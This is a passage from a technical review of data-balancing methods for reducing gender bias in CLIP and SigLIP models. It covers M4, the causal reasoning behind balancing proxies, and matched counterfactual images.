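The occupation appears only with the group in the image labels (correlation 0.58) and only without the group in the caption labels (correlation −0.60). These associations cancel in the merged labels, where group and occupation are independent. A balancing method that used the merged labels would therefore leave these eight examples unchanged, even though CLIP's image and text encoders would each receive biased data.

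M4 therefore treats the image and caption labels as separate entries in s and y, and removes the correlation for all four pairings, including image group with caption occupation and caption group with image occupation. For example, in a picture captioned "photo of man surfing during daytime", the image classifier detects a sport but no gender, and the caption search finds a man but no sport, so only a mixed pairing links men with sport.

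The researchers argue that this gives a stronger guarantee than merging, since anything calculated from independent variables is also independent. That would be right if the two group labels were jointly independent of the two occupation labels, but M4 only checks one pair at a time. For example, a dataset could contain four equally common kinds of picture, in which the group appears in neither source, only in the image, only in the caption, or in both. A label such as "doctor" could apply in exactly the pictures where only one source shows the group. Whether the group is read from the image or the caption, the label would then apply to half of the pictures with the group and half of those without it, so every pair would pass. In the merged labels, it would apply to 67% of the pictures with the group and none of the others. This case is contrived, and a developer concerned about it could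 add the merged labels to s and y.

### Deleting pairs or weighting them

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that finding the best yes-or-no choice for every pair is NP-hard, which means no known method is efficient in every case. The problem becomes much easier if each pair can instead have any weight between 0 and 1. A random draw then decides whether each pair stays. With billions of pairs, this randomness has little effect on the overall statistics.

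The same weights could instead multiply each pair's contribution to the training loss, which would keep all the data and allow Q to be larger than 1. The researchers preferred deletion because earlier work had found that it tends to perform better. They cite *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which studied models large enough to fit all their training data. Deleting examples from the majority group gave low error on the minority group, but giving the minority more weight did not. Intuitively, a model that fits every example perfectly has no loss left for the weights to multiply, but it cannot memorise a deleted example.

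This reason applies only weakly to CLIP, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge. Their models train on a very large dataset for only a few passes, so they don't reach a perfect fit and weights could still have an effect. The evidence from ordinary classifiers is mixed. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for testing how models perform when data sources change, reviews this work and includes a study in which resampling and reweighting were both competitive on common benchmarks. But in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), deletion consistently gave better results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, when the researchers retrained only a model's final layer. Repeating or upweighting examples from small groups also made accuracy for the worst-off group fall sharply during training. Deletion looks like the safer default, though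 none of these studies settles the question for CLIP.

### Earlier methods that only fix group shares

Before M4, computer scientists had studied how to choose balanced subsets, mostly for tasks such as search results and admissions. *Online Set Selection with Fairness and Diversity Constraints* (Stoyanovich, Yang and Jagadish, 2018) presents a method for choosing the K items with the highest total score while keeping the number from each group between a minimum and a maximum. The method can decide on each item as it arrives, so it suits streams of data, but it does not limit what the chosen members of a group have in common.

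If we filled a quota of 300 men and 300 women from the 1,000 photographs using a score that favoured pictures of engineers, we would select all 280 male engineers and 20 other men. The representation bias would be zero, but 93% of the selected men and 10% of the selected women would be engineers, so the association bias would rise from 0.30 to 0.83.

Stoyanovich and colleagues allow several attributes, such as race and gender, to be combined into one. A developer could use this to combine gender with occupation and set a quota for women engineers. That works for one or two labels, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large as labels are added. M4 avoids this problem by constraining each pair of group and label separately. But groups can then still be associated with combinations of labels, as they were in COCO and imSitu.

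Mehrotra and Celis (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, also set limits only on group counts, but unlike M4 they account for labelling errors, by using the probability that a person belongs to a group instead of treating an uncertain label as correct. In their example, White and non-White candidates have similar scores, but labelling errors are more common for the non-White candidates. Taking the top scorers would represent both groups in proportion, whereas a quota based on the faulty labels would not. M4 treats its automatic labels as correct, so its constraints can hold for the labels without holding for the people in the pictures.

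Mehrotra and Celis find approximate solutions by solving a linear program with a variable for every item. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding for web-scale data.

### How well M4 removes correlations

The check with targets of 12% for each perceived gender and 1% for each age group required M4 to balance gender and age and to remove gender's correlations with occupation and age. The table gives the absolute correlations that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured.

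| Correlation of gender with | Before M4 | After M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation, largest value | 0.259 | 0.003 |
| Occupation, median | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Age group, largest value | 0.218 | 0.057 |
| Age group, median | 0.102 | 0.002 |

M4 nearly eliminated the correlations with occupation, but left at least one age group with a correlation about a quarter of the largest original value. The low median for occupations before balancing does not necessarily mean the associations were weak, because the absolute correlation between two yes-or-no variables equals Cramér's V, which understates associations with rare labels. The check also used merged image and caption labels, so it does not test them separately.

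With the 12% target, if both constraints hold exactly, women appear in 12% of the pictures labelled "doctor" and men in 12%, so at least 76% of these pictures must show neither. M4 can move the data towards this by removing pictures of both female and male doctors, even if the two were equally common to begin with. This again happens because pictures of nobody count as examples without the group. If the only constraint were that E[q(s_women − s_men)y_r] be close to zero, the data would just need equal numbers of women and men with each label.

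### Comparison with other methods on tables of data

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared M4 with established methods on two standard tabular datasets about people. The Adult dataset has 48,842 records, and the task is to predict whether a person's income is high or low. The other has 30,000 records of credit card clients, and the task is to predict who will default. On each dataset, they trained a small neural network and measured its association bias for the predicted label, which is the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions.

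| Method | When it acts | Adult: gap (points) | Adult: error (%) | Credit: gap (points) | Credit: error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 18.6 | 14.5 | 2.1 | 17.5 |
| Correlation remover | Before training | 18.9 | 14.7 | 0.8 | 19.6 |
| Reduce-to-binary | Before training | 8.3 | 15.4 | 0.9 | 28.8 |
| M4 | Before training | 9.1 | 15.6 | 1.2 | 17.9 |
| Reduction to cost-sensitive rules | During training | 1.0 | 16.4 | 1.4 | 17.9 |
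| Threshold optimizer | After training | 0.9 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 18.3 |
| Randomized threshold optimizer | After training | 0.8 | 16.9 | 3.3 | 20.7 |

On Adult, M4 halved the gap and raised the error rate by about one point. Reduce-to-binary, which changes the training labels, did about as well, and the correlation remover did not help. The methods that act during or after training reduced the gap to about one point. The best of them, the reduction method, removed most of the gap that M4 left, with an error rate only 0.8 points higher than M4's.

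The credit data is a weaker test, because the gap was only 2.1 points before any correction. M4 and the reduction method gave almost the same result there. The other two methods that act before training reached slightly smaller gaps than M4, but with much higher error rates.

The difference on Adult makes sense because the methods control different things. M4 makes the label independent of sex in the training data, but the network can still make different predictions for men and women if their other characteristics differ. The reduction method restricts the predictions directly, and the threshold methods adjust them afterwards. These methods need a fixed decision to correct, such as whether to predict a default. CLIP has no fixed set of decisions because its users choose their own labels after training, so developers who balance the data have to hope that the effect carries over to labels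 they didn't balance for.

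## Training CLIP on balanced data: the two biases respond differently

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models on original and balanced versions of the same web data to measure how much of the correction carries over to the models. Girrbach and colleagues, working with LAION-400M, could show only that associations in the data predict those in a model. Retraining on changed data tests cause more directly because little else differs between the models.

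The researchers trained each model on 1 billion image-text pairs from the English-language part of WebLI. They used three versions of the data, the first of which was the original. For the second, M4 balanced the shares of perceived men and women and removed the correlation between gender and occupation. For the third, M4 also removed the correlation between gender and the 42 proxies, objects that a large language model had suggested as links between gender and occupations, such as a bench for judges. Without this step, a model might still link pilots with men because cockpits resemble machines, and machines may appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data.

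None of the versions corrected the group shares alone, so the experiment cannot show what that step would do to a model by itself.

M4 removed about 10% of the pairs, so models trained on balanced data saw some pairs twice to reach a billion examples. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues do not expect this to matter, since earlier work suggests that a model still far from convergence learns about as much from a repeated example as from a new one. They trained models of two sizes, with 30 or 100 million parameters in each encoder and vectors of 384 or 768 numbers, using three random seeds per setup.

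### The default between "man" and "woman"

On the 8,000 ImageNet pictures, balancing the data brought the average of p(man) − p(woman) closer to zero, while training on more examples did not. Adding the proxies helped further, particularly in models with long vectors that had trained on many examples.

The proxies concern second-order statistics. Both balanced datasets have the same target shares of women and men, but training on the one with proxies produced a lower first-order bias in the model. The model's first-order bias therefore does not depend only on first-order statistics in the data.

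One possible explanation is the test itself. CLIP associates some objects, such as cars, ties and tools, with men, and the ImageNet proxies include cars, tools, helmets and cameras. The average over these pictures therefore partly measures associations between objects and gender. An average near zero can also hide strong preferences. If a model leaned towards "man" by 0.4 on cars and towards "woman" by 0.4 on handbags, the two would cancel out.

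CLIP's training objective gives another reason to expect this. A model that fitted the objective perfectly would score each caption by its pointwise mutual information with the image, plus a constant. If we treat "man" and "woman" as whole captions, zero-shot classification with these two labels would then give

p(man) = r_man / (r_man + r_woman)

where r_man = P("man" | image) / P("man"), and r_woman is the same ratio for "woman".

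Suppose that "man" is the caption of 6% of all pictures and 8% of car pictures, while "woman" is the caption of 3% of all pictures and 2% of car pictures. Dividing each caption's share of car pictures by its share of all pictures gives 1.33 for "man" and 0.67 for "woman", so the model assigns "man" a probability of 67% for a picture of a car. If a developer halves the weight of every picture captioned "man", the two captions become equally common overall, but "man" also becomes half as common relative to "woman" among car pictures. The two ratios therefore stay in the same proportion, and the probability stays at 67%. Removing the association between gender and cars lowers it to 50%.

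In this idealised model, group shares do not affect the default. Real CLIP models only approximate this ideal, and the experiment did not test whether this is why the proxies helped.

### Associations with occupations

Models trained longer on the original data had larger average differences between their occupation scores for perceived men and perceived women in FairFace, UTKFace and MIAP. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think that longer training lets a model reflect more of the bias in its data, but they did not test this explanation.

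More data can still help with unequal error rates. Sarridis and colleagues compared 194 models and found that those trained on larger datasets tended to be more accurate for the worst-off group (rank correlations of 0.57 for hair colour and 0.41 for cars).

Balancing the data lowered the association bias. Adding the proxies raised it again, although they had reduced representation bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suspect that the constraints the proxies add compete with the original ones. M4 penalises the sum of all violations, so it can leave a violation of 0.01 for "engineer" if this removes violations of 0.02 for "helmet".

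That is plausible, but it fits poorly with the paper's statement that the constraints could still be met at a sampling rate of 90%. Measuring the correlation between gender and occupation that remained in each version of the data would help settle the question. The paper reports such correlations only for a separate check of M4 without the proxies.

A model could also lower both bias scores by becoming unable to tell men from women, which would make it worse at matching pictures with words such as "mother" and "father". To check for this, the researchers had the models label the people in the same three datasets as "man" or "woman". They found no statistically significant difference between models trained on the three versions of the training data.

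### Switching between original and balanced data

In other runs, the researchers switched from one version of the data to the other after 10% or 90% of training. The balanced version in these runs included the proxies. Representation bias depended heavily on which version came last, even when that version made up only the final 10% of training. On the published schedule, the learning rate had fallen to about 30% of its peak by then, so this bias changed quickly even though each training step was small.

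Association bias rose or fell gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data. It made little difference whether the balanced data came first or last.

| Change in training | Representation bias | Association bias |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training on the original data | Little change | Rises |
| Balancing gender and occupations | Falls | Falls |
| Adding proxies to the balancing | Falls further | Rises again |
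| Using balanced data for only the last 10% | Falls strongly | Falls a little |
| Using balanced data for all but the last 10% | Returns towards the original level | Stays mostly reduced |

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, works well against representation bias but less well against association bias. They recommend using balanced data from the start. According to their results, this helps because the model gets more training on balanced data. A model trained on balanced data for only the first 10% of training should end up with about as much association bias as one trained on it for only the last 10%.

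They do not explain why the default changes so easily. It may depend on fewer words than association bias does. CLIP models commonly multiply similarities by about 100 before turning them into probabilities, so "man" gets a probability of 60% when its similarity to a picture exceeds that of "woman" by 0.004. A small shift in the vectors for these two common words could change the default on thousands of pictures at once. Association bias depends on many rarer words, one or more for each occupation, and a shift that affects pictures of men and women equally largely cancels out.

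### Fine-tuning for a single task

Fine-tuning has had more encouraging results with ordinary image classifiers. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 celebrity portraits to recognise bags under the eyes. Half of the portraits showed women, but women made up 20% of the people with eyebags. After fine-tuning, one model's false positive rates for women and men differed by 46 percentage points.

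Raising women's share of the eyebags portraits to 30% in the fine-tuning data reduced the gap to 27 points without lowering performance. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and performance dropped slightly. The test data kept its original skew.

The amount of fine-tuning data needed depended on the task. Wang and Russakovsky compared a model first trained to classify gender with one first trained on a less gendered task. The two models had similar gaps for earrings after fine-tuning on about 512 portraits, but needed about 4,096 for eyebags, which are harder to see and more strongly correlated with gender.

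These classifiers learned one label, and the researchers controlled its gender balance directly. CLIP's final 10% of training covered the whole range of web images, and the test averaged over many occupations. These differences probably explain much of the contrast. The outcome also differs, because a gap in false positive rates is a form of unequal error rates.

Wang and Russakovsky found that fine-tuning can also make up for under-representation. They took a model trained on ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from richer countries, and fine-tuned it on 128 pictures of household objects. The model recognised 8.4% of the objects in a geographically diverse collection when 10% of the fine-tuning pictures came from that collection, and 21.7% when 20% did. A model first trained on more diverse photographs recognised only 13.1% when fine-tuned with the 10% share.

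However, changing a group's share of the data does not always affect accuracy. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray classifier was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A skin lesion classifier, though, was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

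Alloula and colleagues argue that a group's share of the data matters when the pretrained model represents the groups differently. Suppose that, among examples with the same label, the distributions of two groups' vectors differ by at most ε in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. They prove that if only the last layer changes, a new mix of groups can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. With ε = 0.02 and no change in overall accuracy, the limit is four percentage points.

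They also fine-tuned two large radiology models, one of them trained on images and text. Balancing the data by gender or race had little effect on accuracy, while balancing it by the type of X-ray view raised accuracy by two to three points. Alloula and colleagues cite the CLIP experiments among the studies in which balancing helped. The results are compatible, because fine-tuning on balanced data could correct a model's default without making it more accurate for any group.

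Which part of CLIP a developer corrects may also matter. In the harder of two tests in *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), debiasing only the text encoder of a pretrained CLIP model reduced its gender gap from 0.30 to 0.17, while debiasing only the image encoder reduced it to 0.08.

### Fewer pictures of people

On average, balancing the data improved the CLIP models' image classification but worsened their retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. Both effects were statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁵). The change is small where exact scores are available for all three versions. On Caltech, a set of object photographs, a classifier that used CLIP's image vectors and ten examples per category was 88.9% accurate with the original data, 89.2% with balanced data and 89.6% with proxies.

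To find the cause, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared the data before and after balancing. Caption length, word frequencies and the similarity between images and captions barely changed. But an object detector assigned about 25% fewer "adult" labels after balancing, so M4 had removed a disproportionate number of pairs with pictures of people.

ImageNet has few pictures of people, so training a model on fewer of them does little harm to its performance on ImageNet. In COCO, which the researchers used to test retrieval, about 40% of the pictures have captions that mention people. The true share is probably a little lower, because their keyword search also matched the "groom" in a caption about a cat that "grooms itself" and the "mom" in "moment".

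The researchers then deleted image-text pairs with people at random, without balancing anything. The more they deleted, the better the models became at classification and the worse at retrieval. Removing pictures of people is therefore enough to reproduce the effect on quality.

They also tried keeping these pairs but making the captions neutral, for example by replacing "she" with "the person". This largely avoided the change in quality. They did not report the method's effect on bias and postponed further work on it. A model that saw only neutral captions would also learn little about the difference between "mother" and "father".

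### SigLIP on filtered data

The loss in retrieval did not appear in a larger experiment with better data. The researchers removed WebLI pairs whose image and text matched poorly. They then trained two models with SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that learns to predict whether each image and text belong together instead of picking the right match from a batch. Each model trained on 10 billion examples from the filtered data, one without balancing and the other after balancing with proxies.

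SigLIP's scores are not calibrated probabilities, so the researchers changed the test for association bias. They picked one picture of a man and one of a woman at random and had the model choose which one showed a person in a given occupation, such as a nurse. The bias for an occupation is the difference between how often the model chose the man and the woman. The table gives the largest difference for any occupation, in percentage points.

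| Test pictures | Without balancing | With balancing | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

On FairFace, a difference of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender 69% of the time for the most skewed occupation. Balancing reduced this to 65%, so most of the association remained. These numbers are not comparable with the CLIP results, because forced choices can turn a small but consistent difference in scores into a large gap.

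Balancing without the proxies might have reduced the association further, as it did for CLIP, but the researchers did not report that comparison for SigLIP.

The balanced model also scored slightly higher on every quality measure. For retrieval, the table shows how often a correct result was among the model's first five.

| Test | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten examples per class | 70.7% | 71.4% |
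| ImageNet, zero-shot | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, finding the caption | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| COCO, finding the picture | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| Flickr, finding the caption | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Flickr, finding the picture | 94.3% | 94.9% |

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest that better data and a better architecture can offset the harm that balancing does to quality. However, they changed the filtering, the training objective and the amount of training all at once, so the comparison with CLIP cannot show which change made the difference. They also give no margins of error for the SigLIP scores, and some of the gains are only a few tenths of a point.

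### Beyond these models and tests

The same change in the data reduced SigLIP's bias by 12% on one set of test pictures and 28% on another, so the choice of test pictures matters. *From Global to Local* (2025) likewise found that the measured bias of pretrained CLIP models depends on the data used to measure it. It also found that when CLIP encoders were trained further to work with a frozen language model, their representations converged regardless of which CLIP model was used at the start. A less biased CLIP encoder may therefore not make the combined system less biased.

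Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested only perceived gender and its association with occupations, so their results may not hold for race or age. They also did not train any models that generate text or images. They expect that balancing alone will not be enough and recommend combining it with corrections during and after training.

No published study appears to have repeated the main experiment. WebLI is not public. A typical run took 1.3 days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, so 150 runs would occupy those chips for more than six months.

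The closest recent parallel is in small language models trained only on text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, which enlarged the training text by about 59%. Bias grew steadily during training on the original text, as it had in CLIP, but the swapped copies prevented this growth. Adding the same number of random duplicates reduced bias only slightly, so repetition alone does not explain the result.

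Gender-swapping corrects more associations than M4 does. If "she repaired the engine" also appears as "he repaired the engine", the words "repaired" and "engine" occur equally often with both genders, even if nobody has listed either word as an occupation or a proxy.

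## Why a model can keep an association removed from its labels

A model can still link pilots with men through the machinery in a cockpit, even after M4 has made pilots equally common in pictures of men and women. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore balanced such proxies as well as occupations.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of men and 1,000 of women, with 100 pilots in each group, all in cockpits. Of the remaining pictures, 400 of the men's and 100 of the women's contain some other machine. A model that cannot tell a cockpit from other machinery finds machinery in 700 pictures. Since 200 of these show pilots, it gives each of the 700 a 29% chance of showing a pilot, and gives the others no chance. Machinery appears in half of the men's pictures and a fifth of the women's, so the average prediction is 14% for men and 6% for women, although the true rate is 10% for both.

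The gap would disappear if the model could recognise cockpits. It would also disappear if the model took gender into account, because 100 of the 200 women near machinery are pilots, compared with 100 of the 500 men. But that model would rate a woman near any machine as more likely to be a pilot than a man near the same machine, which would be a new bias on pictures from elsewhere.

### The path through a proxy

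A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A two-headed arrow joins variables that are correlated without either causing the other, for instance because they share a cause. A path between two variables can make them dependent whichever way its arrows point, unless two arrows meet head to head, as in talent → fame ← luck. Selecting people by fame opens that path. Talent and luck can be unrelated in the population, but among famous people, those with little talent probably had a lot of luck.

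Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use such a graph to justify balancing the proxies. They assume that the facts of a scene, such as a person's gender, occupation and surroundings, cause what appears in the picture. In the pilot example, the path is

gender ↔ machinery → machine-like shapes in the picture → prediction of "pilot"

Being a pilot also causes machine-like shapes to appear in the picture, so these shapes help the model predict "pilot". Making gender and "pilot" independent doesn't remove the association between gender and machinery, so predictions can still differ by gender. If M4 also makes gender independent of machinery, the average predictions for men and women become equal.

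This works only if the list of proxies is complete. The 42 proxies include headsets and cars but no aircraft or children, so a model can probably still learn the association through proxies missing from the list.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues warn that balancing an incomplete list can even strengthen the dependence. This can happen when two proxies partly cancel each other out. For example, a model might treat machinery and aircraft cabins as signs of a pilot, with each adding 30 percentage points to its prediction.

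| | Machinery | Cabins | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, original | 40% | 10% | 15% |
| Women, original | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Men, machinery balanced | 25% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Women, machinery balanced | 25% | 30% | 16.5% |

Balancing machinery alone doubles the gap and reverses its direction. Causal inference researchers call this kind of increase "bias amplification", a term also used for a model exaggerating its training data.

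This could be one reason adding proxies raised CLIP's association bias, although the researchers suspect that competing constraints are the cause. The graph is less useful for FairFace and UTKFace, because their pictures of faces contain no cockpit or briefcase to affect the prediction. An association measured on these datasets must come from what the model has learned about faces and words.

### When balancing is enough

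Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, derive conditions under which balancing works. They study the weights Kamiran and Calders proposed, which make the label and the sensitive attribute independent.

Weighting by the label alone is not enough and can create representation bias. Suppose a quarter of the pictures show pilots, all of them men, and a third of the other pictures show men. Men then make up half of the collection. If the developer weights the pilot pictures up to half of the data, men's share rises to two thirds.

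Schrouff and colleagues divide the content of an example into three parts: core features, which depend on the label but not on the attribute; features that depend only on the attribute; and entangled features, which depend on both. In wildlife photographs, the label is the species and the attribute is the type of background. The animal's shape is a core feature, snow or grass depends only on the background, and fur colour may depend on both.

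Balancing works if the original data meets two conditions:

1. Among examples with the same label, the core features do not depend on the attribute. For instance, male and female pilots sit in the same kinds of cockpit.
2. Among examples with the same attribute, the remaining features carry no information about the label or the core features. Among women, for instance, hair and background give no clue to who is a pilot.

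The model with the lowest possible loss on the balanced data then uses only the core features. Its average loss stays the same if the link between gender and occupation changes. On the balanced data, it has no association bias and equal error rates.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they concern the best possible model. A real network comes close to that model only if its internal representation keeps the core features separable from the rest, which balancing cannot guarantee. Schrouff and colleagues think this explains why balancing worked only for models pretrained on large datasets in an earlier study.

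### Two cases in which balancing fails

To test the conditions, the researchers trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. They replaced the top of each image with red or blue noise, whose color served as the sensitive attribute. In the original data, the noise was red in 95% of the images in one class and 10% of those in the other.

| Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy without the association | Accuracy in the worst group | Gap in error rates |
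|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% | 0.54 |
| Balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 0.02 |
| Balanced, with an extra marker | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% | 0.09 |
| Balanced, with an entangled colour | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 0.55 |

In the simple case, balancing stopped the model's accuracy from depending on the association, and another classifier could not recover the noise colour from the model's internal representation.

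For the extra marker, the researchers added a green cross at the top left or top right. Its position was related to both the digit and the noise colour through hidden common causes:

digit ↔ position of the cross → green cross in the image → prediction

Schrouff and colleagues balanced the digit classes against the colour but not against the cross. The model relied on the cross, and its accuracy fell by 12 points on images where the cross's position was uninformative. Its error rates also still differed by colour, because the cross and the colour remained correlated (−0.16, compared with −0.60 before balancing). The cross played the same role as machinery in the pilot example. They also regard the leakage that remained after balancing in COCO and imSitu as a failure of this kind.

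In the entangled case, the noise had one colour if either the digit class or the attribute had the value 1, and the other colour if neither did:

digit → colour of the noise ← attribute

A model can have an association bias even when its labels have none and there is no hidden third variable to balance. Suppose that half of the people in a collection are men, half of each gender are pilots, and everyone who is a man or a pilot wears a dark suit. Two thirds of the people in dark suits are then pilots, and nobody without one is. A model whose only input is the suit predicts "pilot" with a probability of two thirds for every man. Only half of the women wear a suit, so the average prediction for women is one third. The model's association bias is the difference, 0.33.

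### Combining balancing with a penalty

If balancing is not enough, a developer might add regularisation, here a penalty during training when the model's outputs differ between groups. Whether this helps depends on the graph.

Schrouff and colleagues penalised differences between colours among images with the same label. In the entangled case, a medium penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group. With the green cross, the penalty reduced accuracy in the worst group to chance, probably because the model came to rely on the cross alone.

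Balancing can also interfere with a penalty that works well without it. Researchers often think of balancing as removing one link from the graph and leaving the others alone, but Schrouff and colleagues prove that this is not true in general. The trouble arises when the features cause the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful:

text → helpfulness ← hidden factor → suffix

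The researchers used Amazon reviews and created the attribute by adding one of two suffixes to common words, turning "the" into "thexxxx" or "theyyyy". In the original data, the text's quality is independent of the suffix, because the path between them in the causal graph has two arrows pointing into helpfulness. Balancing selects reviews partly by their helpfulness, which opens the path and can make quality and suffix dependent.

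Suppose the hidden factor raises helpfulness ratings and usually occurs with the first suffix. Balancing gives extra weight to helpful reviews with the second suffix. Most of these were rated helpful because they were well written, so good writing becomes more common among reviews with the second suffix. In a small simulation of this graph, balancing made the label and the attribute independent (p = 0.34) but created a clear dependence between the features and the attribute (p < 0.0001).

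In that case, a penalty that makes predictions independent of the suffix discards useful information about the text. When the researchers trained on the original reviews, a strong enough penalty kept accuracy steady as the association between suffix and helpfulness varied. When they trained on balanced reviews, medium penalties made accuracy less steady, and accuracy was lower overall.

This may matter for captioned images too. Someone who writes alt-text usually looks at the picture first, so the picture causes the caption. Some of M4's labels come from captions, and for those labels the causal direction may be the same as for the reviews.

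Nobody knows the full graph for real photographs, but a developer can look for signs of each failure. Schrouff and colleagues tried this on CelebA, where about half of the women but only 7% of the men have blond hair. Balancing raised a hair-colour classifier's accuracy in the worst group from 31% to 67% and cut the gap in error rates from 0.24 to 0.13. Pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy but barely changed the gap, so a poor representation was probably not the main problem. A penalty on the original data nearly eliminated the gap, but accuracy in the worst group fell to 15%. They take this as a sign of another confounder, like the green cross, and suggest a method such as M4 that can balance several attributes at once. However, they could not identify the confounder, and M4 can only balance attributes that someone has labelled.

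### Pictures that differ only in the person

One way around this limit is to pair pictures that differ only in the person's apparent gender, which balances even unlabelled objects. Hirota and colleagues did this with synthetic people in COCO photographs. *Balancing the Picture* (Smith, Farinha and colleagues, 2023) made such pairs to measure bias in existing models.

The researchers started with 11,541 COCO photographs of one person whose gender was clear from the captions. They used an image-editing model, InstructPix2Pix, to redraw only the area inside the box around the person. They made 16 edits per photograph and used CLIP's vectors to discard edits that did not resemble real people of the intended gender. This left 3,973 photographs with one female and one male version each. CLIP identified the intended gender in 95.5% of the final edited pictures, compared with 93.6% of the original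 photographs. The researchers had also used CLIP to select the edits, so this is not an independent check.

Smith and colleagues then searched the pictures with gender-neutral captions. They measured bias with MaxSkew, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the over-represented gender's share of the top results to its share of the collection. A value of 0.26 means that this gender appears 30% more often than expected.

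Backgrounds affect this measure. On ordinary COCO photographs, a search method that compared only the words of gender-neutral captions scored 0.29 for the top 25 results, about the same as CLIP's 0.28, although it had no information about gender. Five CLIP-type models scored between 0.22 and 0.28 on a gender-balanced set of real photographs, and between 0.22 and 0.24 on the edited pairs.

The background seems to explain less of the bias measured on real photographs than Smith and colleagues conclude. The original CLIP's score fell only from 0.26 on real photographs to 0.23 on the edited pairs. Even 25 pictures picked at random from a balanced collection score about 0.14, because chance rarely produces an even split. If that baseline also applies to the edited pairs, only about a quarter of the excess above it disappeared. The rest must come from the edited part of the picture, which includes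 the person and any flaws in the editing.

Matched pictures can also serve as training data. In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) generated whole pictures from captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor", changing only the social attributes within each set. They used a technique called Prompt-to-Prompt to keep the other details similar. They generated 5.4 million pictures and kept 170,832 after filtering out poor matches, unsafe content and sets in which CLIP could not detect the intended attributes. In a sample of the race and gender sets, the attribute filter raised the share of pictures that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%.

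The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on 80% of the occupations and tested it on the rest. For combinations of race and gender, the average MaxSkew fell from 1.02 to 0.77. Twelve pictures chosen at random from 12 possible combinations would also score about 1.0 on average, so the starting score alone is not evidence of bias. The drop below that level suggests the fine-tuned model ranks matching pictures of different people closer together.

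Results on real photographs also improved somewhat, with MaxSkew falling from 0.269 to 0.219 on VisoGender and from 0.323 to 0.283 on PATA, a collection of images of people in 24 kinds of scene. But CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 59.3% to 55.4%. The comparison is with CLIP before fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may come from the even mix of people in the new data rather than the matching.

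The main objection to edited pictures is that editing can leave traces that correlate with gender. Smith and colleagues warn that an instruction to make someone "more feminine" might add pink clothes. Studies of edited CelebA faces have found similar problems. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that an existing method for making faces look older left dark patches on some women's chins, because beards correlate with age among the men in the data. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that edits towards "male" removed make-up but kept long hair, following the correlations in CelebA.

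Some of these traces are less harmful than others under Schrouff and colleagues' conditions. If every synthetic woman has slightly smoother skin, a model can use the skin to infer her gender but not her occupation. But if the editor adds a flight attendant's scarf only to female pilots, the scarf depends on both gender and occupation, which is again the entangled case.

Traces also cause problems when only some of the pictures are synthetic. In their COCO experiment, Hirota and colleagues tried adding a synthetic person of the opposite gender for each real one. When they hid the people in real test photographs, the model trained on this mixture guessed one gender 4.6 times as often as the other, compared with 1.1 times for a model trained only on synthetic people. One likely reason is that the real photographs in the mixture showed mostly men, so the model could treat a natural-looking picture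 as a sign of a man.

Because of such risks, *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) avoids generative editing and makes simple changes to images, such as covering objects or blurring the background. In four benchmarks, a classifier given only a list of the detected objects guessed gender correctly 71 to 81% of the time. Covering 10% of the objects changed the measured bias of one CLIP model by 17% on average. The paper recommends reporting this sensitivity alongside any bias score.

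*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) tested models that write captions after seeing a few example pictures with captions, though it did not use matched pairs. Replacing the real example pictures with generated ones reduced gender bias and barely changed caption quality. Most of the models also mentioned gender less often, which could by itself make them look less biased, but bias was also lower among the captions that did mention gender.

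## WebLI-100B and SigLIP 2: more data and debiased data

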